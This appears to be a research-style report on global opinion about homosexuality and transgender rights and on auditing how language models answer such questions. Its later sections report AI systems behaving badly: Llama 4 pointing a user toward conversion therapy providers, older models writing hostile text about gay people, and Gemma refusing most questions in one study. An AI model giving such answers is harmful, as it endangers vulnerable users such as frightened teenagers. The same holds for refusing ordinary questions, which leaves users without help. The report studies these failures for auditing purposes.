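Younger people are more supportive of same-sex marriage in many places. In Taiwan, 75% of adults under 35 favoured it, compared with about a third of older adults. Opinion can also change greatly within a generation. Americans opposed same-sex marriage by 57% to 35% in 2001 and favoured it by 63% to 34% in 2023.

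Same-sex marriage is legal in nearly 40 places, but the law does not always match majority opinion. South Africa has allowed it since 2006, although 59% of South Africans opposed it in 2023. Majorities in Japan, Vietnam and Italy favoured it, but those countries did not allow it.

### The countries Pew left out

The 32 places hold about 3.8 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people. The largest countries missing are China, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Russia, Ethiopia and Egypt. Most of the world's people would favour same-sex marriage only if about half the people in the missing countries did too.

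China has almost a third of those people, and the evidence on attitudes there conflicts. In the Williams Institute's online survey, 52% agreed that same-sex couples have the same right to marry as other couples, and 37% somewhat agreed. But 89% of the respondents had been to college, compared with 15% of Chinese adults. *Positive Attitudes Toward LGBTQ People in Mainland China* also cites the Chinese General Social Survey, in which, between 2010 and 2018, more than 75% of people considered same-sex sexual behaviour always or mostly wrong. In the World Values Survey, 11% of Chinese respondents agreed that same-sex couples are as good at being parents as other couples.

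Even if the most favourable of these figures were right and 89% of Chinese people supported same-sex marriage, a world majority in favour would require support from almost a third of people in the other missing countries. If China were evenly split, a majority would require support from half of them. Either level seems unlikely across countries such as Pakistan, Egypt and Ethiopia, given what surveys there have found about attitudes to homosexuality.

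A world majority in favour of same-sex marriage is therefore improbable. A majority against it is more likely, but we can't establish one by assuming that everyone who thinks homosexuality is wrong also opposes same-sex marriage, because that assumption fails in India, a very large country.

### Support for civil unions and equal treatment

Pew asked only whether people favoured or opposed same-sex marriage. Ipsos (2026), a polling company that surveys attitudes to LGBT people each year, also let people choose "some kind of legal recognition, but not to marry". It surveyed 19,019 adults under 75 online in 26 countries between 24 April and 8 May 2026. The table compares the two polls in some of the countries that both covered.

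| Country | Favour marriage (Pew, 2022–23) | Marriage (Ipsos, 2026) | Legal recognition only (Ipsos) | No recognition (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 92% | 73% | 6% | 8% |
| Japan | 68% | 34% | 27% | 10% |
| United States | 63% | 56% | 11% | 18% |
| Thailand | 60% | 63% | 12% | 10% |
| Singapore | 45% | 26% | 23% | 29% |
| Poland | 41% | 33% | 30% | 24% |
| South Korea | 41% | 28% | 16% | 27% |
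| South Africa | 38% | 49% | 12% | 22% |

The rest were unsure. Support for marriage in Japan was half as high in the Ipsos survey as in Pew's. Opinion may have changed in the three years between the surveys, but many of the Japanese who only "somewhat" favoured marriage probably chose a civil union, or no opinion, when those options were offered. Only one in ten wanted no recognition at all, so the lower support for marriage doesn't mean the Japanese were hostile.

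Poland is the clearest case for civil unions. A third of Poles wanted marriage for same-sex couples and another 30% wanted some other form of legal recognition, so 63% wanted one or the other. Across the 23 countries in every wave of the survey, 53% chose marriage and 13% chose lesser recognition. The combined 66% is down from 74% in 2021.

Support for equal treatment is wider still. On average, 75% agreed that lesbian, gay and bisexual people should be protected from discrimination in jobs, housing and businesses such as shops. Even in Turkey, where 16% supported same-sex marriage, 51% agreed. In Peru, 26% supported same-sex marriage and 76% supported these protections.

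The wording matters here too. When Ipsos asked instead about "laws banning discrimination", average support was only 52%, although no more than 19% were opposed. Apparently, many people who support equal treatment in principle don't take a side on a law to enforce it.

The Ipsos survey can't fill the gaps in Pew's data because it did not cover China, India, Indonesia or Nigeria, and its 26 countries hold only about a fifth of the world's people. Ipsos also warns that its samples in ten countries, including Brazil, Mexico, South Africa, Thailand and Turkey, are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. This may explain why it found support for same-sex marriage in South Africa to be 11 points higher than Pew's face-to-face survey did.

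### Surveys on gender identity

The World Values Survey questionnaire for 2017 to 2022 appears to have no question about transgender people, but the Ipsos survey includes questions about them that are comparable across many countries.

In each of the 26 countries, most people said transgender people should be protected from discrimination, from 51% in Turkey to 87% in Thailand. The average was 73%, compared with 75% for lesbian, gay and bisexual people, and the two figures were within six points of each other in every country. On average, 65% thought transgender people face a great deal or a fair amount of discrimination.

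Opinion on specific policies was much more divided:

- With parental consent, 50% would allow transgender teenagers to receive gender-affirming care, meaning care that supports a person's gender identity, and 36% would not.
- Only 40% thought health insurance should cover the costs of gender transition like those of any other medical procedure, and 47% disagreed.
- In sport, 22% supported letting transgender athletes compete according to their gender identity, and 48% opposed it. Opponents outnumbered supporters in 24 of the 26 countries. South Africa was evenly split, and Thailand was in favour.

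In 2025, 47% would let transgender people use single-sex facilities, such as public toilets, that match their gender identity, and 46% wanted passports and other official documents to have an option besides male and female.

The question about teenagers gave "counselling and hormone replacement treatment" as examples of care. Many parents might accept counselling for a 14-year-old but not hormones, and the answers don't show support for each separately. An AI that cited the 50% as support for giving hormones to minors would claim more than the survey measured.

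Predicting these views from attitudes to gay people would often give wrong answers. The next table shows the share of respondents in the 2026 survey who supported each of three policies.

| Country | Same-sex marriage | Care for transgender teenagers | Transgender athletes competing by gender identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 73% | 39% | 20% |
| Great Britain | 66% | 37% | 15% |
| Thailand | 63% | 79% | 44% |
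| United States | 56% | 40% | 21% |
| Japan | 34% | 57% | 17% |
| South Korea | 28% | 49% | 13% |
| Singapore | 26% | 59% | 25% |

Swedes are more than twice as likely as Singaporeans to support same-sex marriage, but much less likely to support care for transgender teenagers. Marriage is an agreement between adults, whereas questions about gender identity involve children's ability to make medical decisions and fairness in women's sport.

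People also seem to have turned against particular policies much more than against equal treatment in general. Since 2021, support for letting transgender athletes compete according to their gender identity has fallen from 50% to 31% in Spain, from 33% to 17% in Canada and from 24% to 15% in Great Britain. Between 2023 and 2026, support for gender-affirming care for teenagers fell from 58% to 43% in Canada and from 51% to 39% in Sweden. The change extends beyond the West, with support on the athlete question falling from 48% to 23% in Argentina. Average support for protecting transgender people from discrimination fell only from 76% to 73% between 2023 and 2026.

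### Third-gender recognition and Iran's law on transition

Laws are another reason to consider gender identity separately from homosexuality. Iran permits gender transition but punishes same-sex acts, in some cases with death. A transgender woman who transitions there may therefore have a legal status that a gay man can't have. The law treats transition as a way to become a man or a woman, which doesn't require accepting same-sex relationships.

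India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nepal have legally recognised a third gender. South Asia has long had communities such as hijras, most of whom were recorded as male at birth and live in a distinct social role. Recognising hijras as a third gender is different from recognising transgender women as women. Someone could support the first and reject the second, because a third category implies that its members are neither men nor women.

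India's law on gender identity changed this year. In 2014 its Supreme Court affirmed that transgender people may identify their own gender, and a 2019 act included a right to a "self-perceived gender identity". According to PRS India's *Issues for Consideration* (2026), an amendment bill of March 2026 removed that right. The bill kept hijras and similar communities in the definition of a transgender person, along with people born with intersex variations, but removed trans men, trans women and genderqueer people. It also required a medical board's recommendation before an official could issue an identity certificate.

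The government argued that the old definition was too vague to identify the people the law was meant to help. PRS India, which analyses legislation, questions whether a medical board can identify members of a social and cultural community. Both houses of parliament passed the bill on 25 March and the president signed it, according to JURIST's *India passes transgender rights amendment* (2026), although an expert committee appointed by the Supreme Court had asked the government to withdraw it.

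The Supreme Court is considering whether the amendment is constitutional. It had about 15 petitions before it in August (The Pioneer's *Old transgender ID cards valid till law challenge decided*, 2026). A women's group filed another in late October, arguing that medical treatment, however extensive, does not alter a person's biological sex (Jain's *Can Trans Women Claim Women's Rights?*, 2026). Transgender and feminist groups criticised this petition, and the case was still open in early November (Hindustan Times' *New plea in Transgender Act case before SC invites censure*, 2026).

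Pakistan's law is also in dispute. In 2023 its Federal Shariat Court ruled that parts of a 2018 act, including the right to a self-perceived gender identity, were contrary to Islam. None of these laws measures public opinion. India, for example, moved from self-identification to medical boards without any survey showing that Indians had changed their minds.

### "Should same-sex couples be allowed to marry?"

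The data give a range for world support for same-sex marriage, but they don't establish a majority on either side. A majority-weighted model could defend this reply: "The world is divided. In surveys from 2022 and 2023 in countries with nearly half the world's people, about 50% favoured same-sex marriage and 46% opposed it. Most other countries, including China, have no comparable figures, and support in many of them is probably lower."

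The model couldn't defend a plain yes, because 50% support is more than the opposition but not a clear majority, and that lead would probably disappear in a survey of the whole world. A plain no would rest on guesses about the views of more than half of humanity. The model could add that many people oppose same-sex marriage or are unsure about it but support civil unions, as in Poland and Japan, but it has no world figure for civil unions either.

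The model would then call homosexuality wrong, oppose making it a crime and take no position on marriage. Few people would reach that combination by reasoning. It results from taking the majority answer to each question separately, a method that doesn't require the answers to be consistent.

### "Is a trans woman a woman?"

None of the international surveys described here included the question of whether trans women are women, so the data don't support any majority answer. Answers about sport or medical care can't be used instead. People who think trans women are women may still want separate rules for elite sport, and people who disagree may still want the law to protect trans women from losing their jobs.

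People disagree about whether trans women are women partly because they mean different things by "woman". Those who say no usually mean biological sex, which they regard as fixed and as the reason women need certain rights and spaces of their own. Those who say yes usually mean a person's gender identity and the life she leads as a woman, and they argue that she knows this about herself better than a doctor or an official does. A poll would partly measure how people use the word, and translation would make the results harder to compare between countries.

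A model could say, "It depends partly on whether 'woman' refers to biological sex or to gender identity, and people disagree about which it should be. No survey shows which view most of the world holds." It could add that most people in all 26 countries in the 2026 Ipsos survey wanted transgender people to be protected from discrimination, as long as it didn't present those countries as representative of the world. A developer who wants the model to answer yes or no will have to choose the answer on grounds other than world opinion.

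A trans woman in Mumbai who asks the same question may want to know her legal position, and the model can help with that whatever the public thinks. It should tell her that the 2026 amendment removed the right to a self-perceived identity and that the Supreme Court has yet to rule on the amendment. If she already has a transgender identity card, it should also tell her that the government told the court in August that older cards remain valid until the court decides the case. Officials had cancelled some cards by then, and the court told the people affected to apply individually.

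## Testing what current models say

A model that followed the world majority would call homosexuality wrong, oppose making it a crime and take no side on same-sex marriage. To find out whether current models answer this way, researchers ask them survey questions and compare the replies with the public's. Most of the published tests suggest that models lean towards Western opinion and are more accepting than the world's public. The evidence is patchy, though, because the tests with results on homosexuality mostly used old or very small models, and the tests of recent models mostly cover values in general.

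### How to run an audit

An audit starts with questions that a survey has already asked the public. Here those would include Pew's questions about morality and marriage and ILGA's question about criminal charges. The auditor asks the model each question separately, using the survey's exact words and answer options, then asks it again the way a user would ("Is homosexuality wrong?"). Someone then sorts the free-form answers into the survey's categories, with an extra category for answers that take no position.

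Models don't reply the same way every time, so the auditor has to repeat each question. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found that one common measure of distance needed about 100 replies to stabilize and another needed several hundred. Most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

The auditor then repeats the whole set in several languages and with country prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a typical person from a named country. Answers without country prompting show what users get by default, and majority-weighted norms concern these answers. Answers with country prompting show how well the model can portray a country's opinions. A model could portray Nigerian opinion accurately and still, by default, tell a Nigerian user that there is nothing wrong with homosexuality.

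Results should list refusals separately from answers. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) asked models to describe the moral and political values of people in pictures. Google's Gemma 4 refused more than 90% of the time, so the team had to analyse it separately.

Researchers often try to get rid of refusals instead. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026), a study of how models represent 40 countries, discarded refused answers and asked again. Libovický reworded some questions, for example from "your life" to "human life", partly so that models would answer them. Both choices make sense in studies of how closely models match national opinion, but in an audit of moral answers, a refusal is a result. If a model declines to judge homosexuality nine times and condemns it once, reporting that all of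 its answers condemned it would be misleading.

### Measuring the distance from the public

The auditor needs a number for how far a model's answers are from the public's. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used the Wasserstein distance. It puts the answer options in order and measures how far people would have to move along them to turn one set of answers into the other. For a question with N options, the distance D is:

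D = (|M₁ − P₁| + |M₂ − P₂| + … + |Mₙ₋₁ − Pₙ₋₁|) ÷ (N − 1)

M₁ is the share of the model's answers that are the first option, M₂ is the share that are either of the first two options, and so on. P₁ and P₂ are the same shares for the public. D is 0 if the two sets of answers match and 1 if they are at opposite ends of the scale. Liu and colleagues subtract D from 1 to get an alignment score for each question, then average the scores over all their questions.

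Pew's moral question has three main answers, which we can order as "unacceptable", "not a moral issue" and "acceptable". Weighted by population, the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey split roughly 56–22–22 once we leave out people who gave some other answer or none. Suppose a model calls homosexuality unacceptable in 5% of its replies, not a moral issue in 35% and acceptable in 60%. Then P₁ is 0.56 and M₁ is 0.05, while P₂ is 0.78 and M₂ is 0.40:

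D = (0.51 + 0.38) ÷ 2 = 0.45

The same model would be closer to Americans, at 0.36, based on Pew's May 2025 survey. The next table compares it with three other hypothetical models.

| Imaginary model | Unacceptable | Not a moral issue | Acceptable | Distance from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly accepting | 5% | 35% | 60% | 0.45 |
| Always gives the middle answer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.39 |
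| Always gives the majority's answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.33 |
| Copies the public's split | 56% | 22% | 22% | 0 |

This measure rewards a model for reproducing disagreement, so a model that followed plain majority rule would score 0.33. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a model has majority-weighted norms, and an auditor who wants to know whether a model follows the majority should also report its most common answer.

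The order of the options is a judgement too. Someone who thinks morality doesn't apply to homosexuality is arguably closer to accepting it than to condemning it, but the formula places that person halfway between the two.

### How audits mislead

Survey questions usually force a choice. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt based on the World Values Survey's question about neighbours. The prompt lists nine groups, including homosexuals, and instructs the model to return only the numbers of those it would not like to have as neighbours, or an empty line if there are none. Replies in this format are easy to score, but the format doesn't allow objections to the question, so an empty line could reflect tolerance or a refusal to answer.

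Hardly anyone asks a chatbot survey questions. Libovický cites research in which models' survey answers were inconsistent with their longer writing, and warns that a model might endorse a value when asked directly but write text that reflects a different one. For example, a model could answer every time that homosexuality is "acceptable" and still write a story in which the only gay character is miserable.

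In other research that Libovický reviews, rephrasing questions and answers greatly changed models' replies, much as it does with people. The order of the options could have a similar effect. If a model tended to pick the first option, an audit that always listed "morally acceptable" first would make it look more tolerant than it is. An auditor can guard against both effects by shuffling the options and trying several wordings.

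Another solution is to ask the model for percentages, such as "31% would choose the first answer", instead of asking it to choose an answer. This seems to give more consistent results. Daryani and colleagues cite a test in which rewording the prompts barely changed the percentages, with correlations above 0.96. But the model is then estimating what a group of people would say, so the method works better for country prompting than for finding out what the model tells users.

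Libovický's own experiments show how much the set-up can matter. Libovický put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, each with seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough guide to its size). In some prompts the models had to answer with only a number, and in others they had to reason first. Libovický also compared greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, with sampling, which picks partly by chance and is what chatbots normally use.

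With reasoning and sampling, the answers of a model from the French company Mistral had a mean squared difference from Americans' answers of 0.022, about the same as the difference between some pairs of Western countries. When the same model answered the same questions with reasoning and greedy decoding, the difference was 0.188, nearly three times as large as the one between Germans and Iranians (0.069). Depending on the decoding method, a researcher could have reported that the model answers like Americans or that its answers don't resemble those of any country's public.

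The two standard measures also agree only loosely, with a correlation of 0.47 across all the experiments. Neither captures how opinions go together. For instance, people who want religion to play a larger role in society are probably more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these patterns in models and people and found that every model was further from the human populations than those populations were from each other. The models' answers were too predictable, even where their averages were close to the public's.

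In an audit on LGBTQ questions, a model could match the average view on both marriage and criminal punishment without reflecting how people combine the two. A test that uses one set-up and reports one score deserves little confidence. Results are more convincing when different methods agree.

### The lean towards Western opinion

Two early studies shaped this research. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic, led by Esin Durmus, built GlobalOpinionQA from questions in the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys. They compared the probabilities Claude gave to each answer with how people in different countries had replied. A 2024 study by Yan Tao and colleagues in *PNAS Nexus* used the World Values Survey to test successive versions of OpenAI's GPT models. According to Daryani and colleagues, both studies found that models' answers often resembled opinion in the United States and in English-speaking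 and Protestant European countries.

Tao's team placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which plots countries' values on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance and gender equality. Ten survey questions determine the position, and one of them asks how justifiable homosexuality is. A model's place on the map therefore partly reflects its attitude to homosexuality, but its answers to the other nine questions could offset or hide that attitude.

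Tao's team also used only the model's most likely answer and measured its squared difference from the public's. Libovický found that combining these two choices makes models look further from the public than they do when their answers are sampled. This may have exaggerated the GPT models' distance from every country, but it wouldn't explain why they were closest to Western countries.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) gives separate figures for homosexuality. The researchers gave models pairs of sentences such as "In Nigeria homosexuality is always justifiable" and "In Nigeria homosexuality is never justifiable", and calculated which one each model gave a higher probability. They repeated this with other word pairs, such as "right" and "wrong", and averaged the results into a score for each country. The table compares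 these scores with the World Values Survey, with −1 for "never justifiable" and 1 for "always justifiable". A higher variance means that scores differ more between countries.

| | Average score for homosexuality | Variance between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | −0.40 | 0.209 |
| BLOOM | 0.87 | 0.002 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.58 | 0.011 |
| Qwen | 0.47 | 0.007 |
| OPT-125M | 0.26 | 0.005 |
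| GPT-2 Large | −0.09 | 0.018 |

All five models rated homosexuality as more acceptable than people did, and their scores had at most a tenth of the variance between countries. Averaged over all 19 of the survey's moral topics, the models were also more accepting and varied less between countries, though the difference in variance was smaller.

These figures are less decisive than they look. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and GPT-2 came out in 2019, years before ChatGPT. The researchers also replaced missing survey answers with 0 on a scale that starts at 1, which lowered the public's average by counting a person who refused to answer as more disapproving than one who said "never justifiable". A difference between two sentence probabilities has different units from a survey answer, so the sizes of the variances aren't strictly comparable.

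Comparing rankings avoids the problem with units. In the survey, homosexuality divided countries more than any other topic except sex before marriage. BLOOM and Qwen ranked it among the topics on which countries agree most, which is a real failure, at least for models of this size.

Larger models generally match the surveys better, but not always. Several of the same researchers tested 20 models, up to GPT-4o, and measured how well each one's scores correlated with the surveys (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*). GPT-4o reached 0.50 with the World Values Survey and 0.62 with Pew's 2013 survey. A 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 scored −0.33 and −0.60, which means it tended to rate behaviour as more acceptable where people rated it as less acceptable.

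A model can get a correlation like GPT-4o's by reflecting that people everywhere dislike theft more than divorce, without capturing any of the differences between Nigeria and Sweden. Correlation also ignores the overall level, so a model could rate everything as more acceptable than people do and still get a perfect score. Homosexuality was among the ten topics with the largest average errors, at 0.61 on a scale two points wide, although that average includes models as old as GPT-2. The researchers asked GPT-4o for a rating directly but scored the downloadable models by their sentence probabilities, so the results aren't fully comparable.

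Liu and colleagues compared eight models, including GPT-5 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 66 countries on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked each model to state percentages. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment score, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 with the United States and 0.79 with Egypt and Myanmar.

The researchers also compared the average of all countries' answers with each country's own answers. The average was a closer match than DeepSeek-R1 for most countries, especially developing ones such as Egypt, Libya and Myanmar, but DeepSeek-R1 was closer to some developed countries. Taken as a whole, its answers to these questions leaned away from world opinion and towards opinion in richer countries. The scores don't show how strongly its answers on homosexuality leaned this way.

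### What changes when the prompt names a country

Daryani and colleagues published the most recent of these tests in September 2026. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate how people would answer the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The prompts described "a population of adults" with no country, adults in a named country, or adults in a named country in a particular year. The team asked each question ten times and averaged the percentages. Newer versions of these models have since come out.

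When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average between 0.49 and 0.62 units from the 40 countries' real positions. Those countries are on average 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so answers at the centre would have been closer. This is further evidence that models don't give world-average answers by default.

Naming the country cut the error by more than half in every model. The table shows each model's remaining error, how far it shifted countries towards self-expression values, and how out of date its answers were.

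| Model | Distance from the country's latest position | Shift towards self-expression values | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.15 | 0.00 | 4.5 years |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 7.0 years |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 6.0 years |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.24 | 0.12 | 4.7 years |

Three of the four models made countries look more tolerant and individualistic than the survey did, but the shifts were small, much smaller than the gaps in the study of tiny models. A recent model that is told which country to describe can get fairly close to that country's values.

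Accuracy varied more between countries than between models. The average error was smallest for Iran, at 0.09, and largest for Thailand, at 0.40. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries with the largest errors. South Koreans' habit of avoiding the ends of a scale when they fill in questionnaires may be part of the reason, because a model that learned about South Korea from news and fiction would not necessarily reproduce it. A shortage of text in local languages can't easily explain the errors, since most of these countries have plenty of it online.

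The models were worse at following change. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, they reproduced only about half to two thirds of the movement. Adding the year to the prompt hardly helped. Six countries had reversed direction over the two decades, among them India, Indonesia and South Korea. Across these six countries, the four models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 cases, none of them for India.

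This matters to a developer who wants to ask the model what the world thinks instead of using surveys. Opinion in India alone can determine whether a majority in Pew's 25 countries condemns homosexuality, and it has been hard to track even with survey data. A model's estimate could be several years old and miss a later change.

Country prompting also has a practical limit, because most users never mention where they are from. A developer who wanted the chatbot's norms to vary by country would have to identify the country some other way, for example from the user's language.

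### Language and the developer's country

When Durmus and her colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, Claude's answers did not move closer to those of people who speak these languages. But Liu and colleagues later tested eight languages with newer models and stated percentages, and found that using the local language brought the answers closer to national opinion in more than 82% of 240 comparisons.

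The gains were often modest. These are the alignment scores with Chinese respondents:

| Prompt | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Chinese, no country | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| English, told to answer as someone from China | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Chinese, told to answer as someone from China | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Naming the country helped GPT-5 much more than switching to Chinese did, while the reverse was true for DeepSeek-V3. Switching to German did not improve GPT-5's score. A user in Jakarta who writes in Indonesian may therefore get answers a little closer to Indonesian opinion than one who writes in English, but this can't be assumed.

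*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) also reports that some models express different values in different languages, and contrasts a small Llama model's replies to the same prompt in English and Hindi. None of these results is specific to homosexuality. To test whether answers on that topic vary by language, auditors could easily ask "Is homosexuality wrong?" in Hindi, Arabic, Swahili and Swedish and compare the replies.

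A model's country of origin also doesn't predict its values very well. With English prompts, DeepSeek-R1 was closer to American opinion (0.90) than to Chinese opinion (0.82), and GPT-5 was marginally closer to Chinese opinion than either DeepSeek model was. In Daryani's test, the Chinese model Qwen moved countries furthest towards self-expression values and made them look more secular than they are, whereas the three American models made them look slightly more traditional. Country of origin may be a poor predictor because Chinese and American developers train on much of the same online text.

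For the Gulf, results exist for two older Falcon models, developed in Abu Dhabi. In the 20-model study, the one with 40 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.67 with Pew's survey and did particularly well in parts of the Middle East. A smaller but newer Falcon model had a correlation of −0.42. Neither result shows what a chatbot adapted to Emirati law would say, since that would depend more on the adaptation than on the underlying model.

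### Hostile answers and the progressive slant

A model can lean towards acceptance in surveys and still treat LGBTQ people badly in conversation. In October 2026 the British publication QueerAF reported on how Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT discuss transgender people. Parsons (2026), in *Revealed*, describes how QueerAF and the researcher Chloe Turner collected themes and questions from readers and put 168 questions to each chatbot. The questions covered history, safety, policy, healthcare, politics and personal experience. Of the 504 responses, 94% contained at least one legal or medical term.

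When asked why some people are transgender, all three chatbots described a mix of biological and other factors. Turner argues that this supposedly neutral language treats trans lives as something for doctors and courts to rule on and neglects what trans people know about themselves. The replies also relied heavily on British institutions and disputes, such as the Equality Act and the Cass Review of gender care for young people.

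The 94% is hard to interpret by itself, because one legal or medical term was enough for an answer to count, and an answer about healthcare or policy could hardly avoid using one. A chatbot asked why some people are left-handed would probably talk about biology too. Doing the same count for questions about gay people or another minority would show whether chatbots treat trans people differently. The investigation is better evidence about framing than about hostility. For example, ChatGPT also told QueerAF that being transgender is generally not considered a choice or a result of bad parenting.

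In a more serious example, GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, asked Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025 about "unwanted same-sex attraction", a phrase that promoters of conversion therapy often use. Conversion therapy attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, and all major American medical and mental health organisations have condemned it. According to GLAAD's *Build for Everyone* (2026), Llama 4 replied that some people looking for therapy explore conversion therapy. Gay Express' *Meta Under Fire After AI Recommends ‘Conversion Therapy’* adds that the reply named providers but also mentioned that many professionals criticise the practice.

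GLAAD illustrates the finding with a screenshot of one reply, which shows that Llama 4 could answer this way but not how often it did. The model is also now more than a year and a half old. Even a rare answer like this could do harm, since the people most likely to type that phrase include teenagers who are frightened of being gay. Public opinion doesn't affect whether the therapy works, so a majority-weighted model should give the medical evidence as well.

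Tests of older models found cruder hostility. GLAAD cites a 2024 UNESCO study in which Llama 2 produced negative content about gay people in about 70% of cases and GPT-2 in about 60%, such as the statement that a gay person "was regarded as a freak". *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on 45,540 pairs of German sentences, where a score of 50% means no bias in either direction. On average, bias was highest against transgender and non-binary people. Scores for anti-trans bias ranged from 11.8% in GPT-2 to 96.2% in a small BLOOM model. These models are too old and small to represent current chatbots, but the wide range shows that results for one model are a poor guide to another.

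Other researchers have found a progressive slant. A 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, as summarised by Howard and colleagues, used Pew's American polls to examine whose opinions models reflect. Models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated Americans with high incomes. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the small models in their first study as generally reflecting a rather liberal view. GLAAD also acknowledges research on ideological skew in several popular models.

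The two sets of findings can both be true because they come from different tests, both of which included GPT-2. When researchers compared the probabilities of "homosexuality is right" and "homosexuality is wrong", the medium-sized GPT-2 gave the first a higher probability. When UNESCO let GPT-2 write freely about gay people, most of what it wrote was negative. An auditor who had run only one of these tests would have called the model progressive or homophobic, depending on the test.

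People also disagree about what an unbiased answer would be. Meta had announced that its AI would present both sides of contentious issues without passing judgement, and GLAAD blames that kind of even-handedness for the reply about conversion therapy. Someone who thinks homosexuality is wrong might see the same even-handedness as overdue. A chatbot that says there is nothing wrong with homosexuality is much more liberal than the world's public but ordinary by Swedish standards.

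## Finding out who sets a model's answers

An audit can show that a chatbot treats homosexuality as acceptable, but not who decided that it should. The chatbot may be following a rule its developer published, a public consultation, a government's demand or another company's instructions. Or nobody may have decided, and the answer may reflect an attitude in the model's training text.

The best place to start is with the rules developers publish. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that leading AI developers around the world have begun to publish descriptions of how their models should behave, although they have little independent guidance on how to write them. The relevant documents are OpenAI's Model Spec for ChatGPT and Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

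### Whose instructions ChatGPT follows

Several parties can influence a single ChatGPT answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) sorts their instructions into five levels of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one.

| Level | Who writes the instruction | Example | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI | No hateful content about protected groups | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, for one product or group of users | Different rules for users of different ages | Only OpenAI |
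| Developer | A company that builds an app on the model | A church's app that answers according to its doctrine | OpenAI |
| User | The person typing, or OpenAI as a default | A request for an essay in favour of same-sex marriage | OpenAI or the app's developer |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a weak default | No topic is off limits | Anyone, even without saying so |

The church's app and the essay are hypothetical. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec since October 2025, most recently on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. The "red-line principles", OpenAI's promises about what it will never allow, are also the same. The October 2025 text is therefore still a good guide to the basic structure, though individual rules and examples may have changed.

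If an app that runs on an OpenAI model replies that homosexuality is a sin, an auditor can ask ChatGPT the same question in a new conversation without stored memories or custom instructions. If ChatGPT gives a balanced answer, the app's maker probably changed the app's answer. OpenAI permits such changes. In one of its examples, a developer has the model argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

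If ChatGPT gives the same answer as the app, the next step is to look for a matching rule in the edition in force at the time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, so an auditor who keeps dated answers can check whether they changed when a rule did. Even if they did, the rule may not be the cause, because OpenAI replaced or adjusted its models many times over the same months, and a new model could answer differently under the same rules.

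### Morality, punishment and gender identity under OpenAI's rules

ChatGPT gives balanced answers on disputed subjects by default, but OpenAI wants a plain answer where there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective". For example, the model should just say yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. When asked about the jirga, a council that settles disputes under Pashtun customary law, it should describe the institution and criticism of it without suggesting that modern courts should replace it.

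Someone still has to decide whether "Is homosexuality wrong?" counts as a disputed question. Worldwide it clearly is, since an estimated 57% of people would say yes and 43% would not. Most people in Sweden would find it about as ambiguous as the question about tall people. In another of OpenAI's examples, a man asks whether it is okay that he likes reading hardcore erotica with his wife, and the approved reply tells him there is nothing wrong with it. Plenty of religious people would disagree, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't always require worldwide agreement before its model takes a position. By analogy, a user who asks "Is it okay that I'm gay?" would probably get reassurance, while one who asks whether homosexuality is wrong might get a survey of views.

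These rules give the majority view no extra weight. The model also should not change its stance just to agree with the user, so a pastor and a gay activist should get the same facts. Either can ask for a one-sided essay instead of a balanced answer, because by default the model should argue for nearly any position on request.

Stricter rules apply to requests about punishment. OpenAI tells its models to refuse to list reasons for putting Christians in camps, because that would advocate interning people for their identity. The models should offer to discuss religious persecution instead. A request for reasons to imprison gay people looks similar, but the root rule against hateful content, which names sexual orientation, allows factual and educational treatment. The Ghanaian student writing about her country's bill should therefore still get the arguments on both sides. Explaining a case for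 prison will sometimes be hard to distinguish from making one.

The request "Help me report my neighbour" is easier to decide. The red-line principles rule out using OpenAI's models for persecution, and a separate root rule protects people's private information. Either would be enough reason to refuse.

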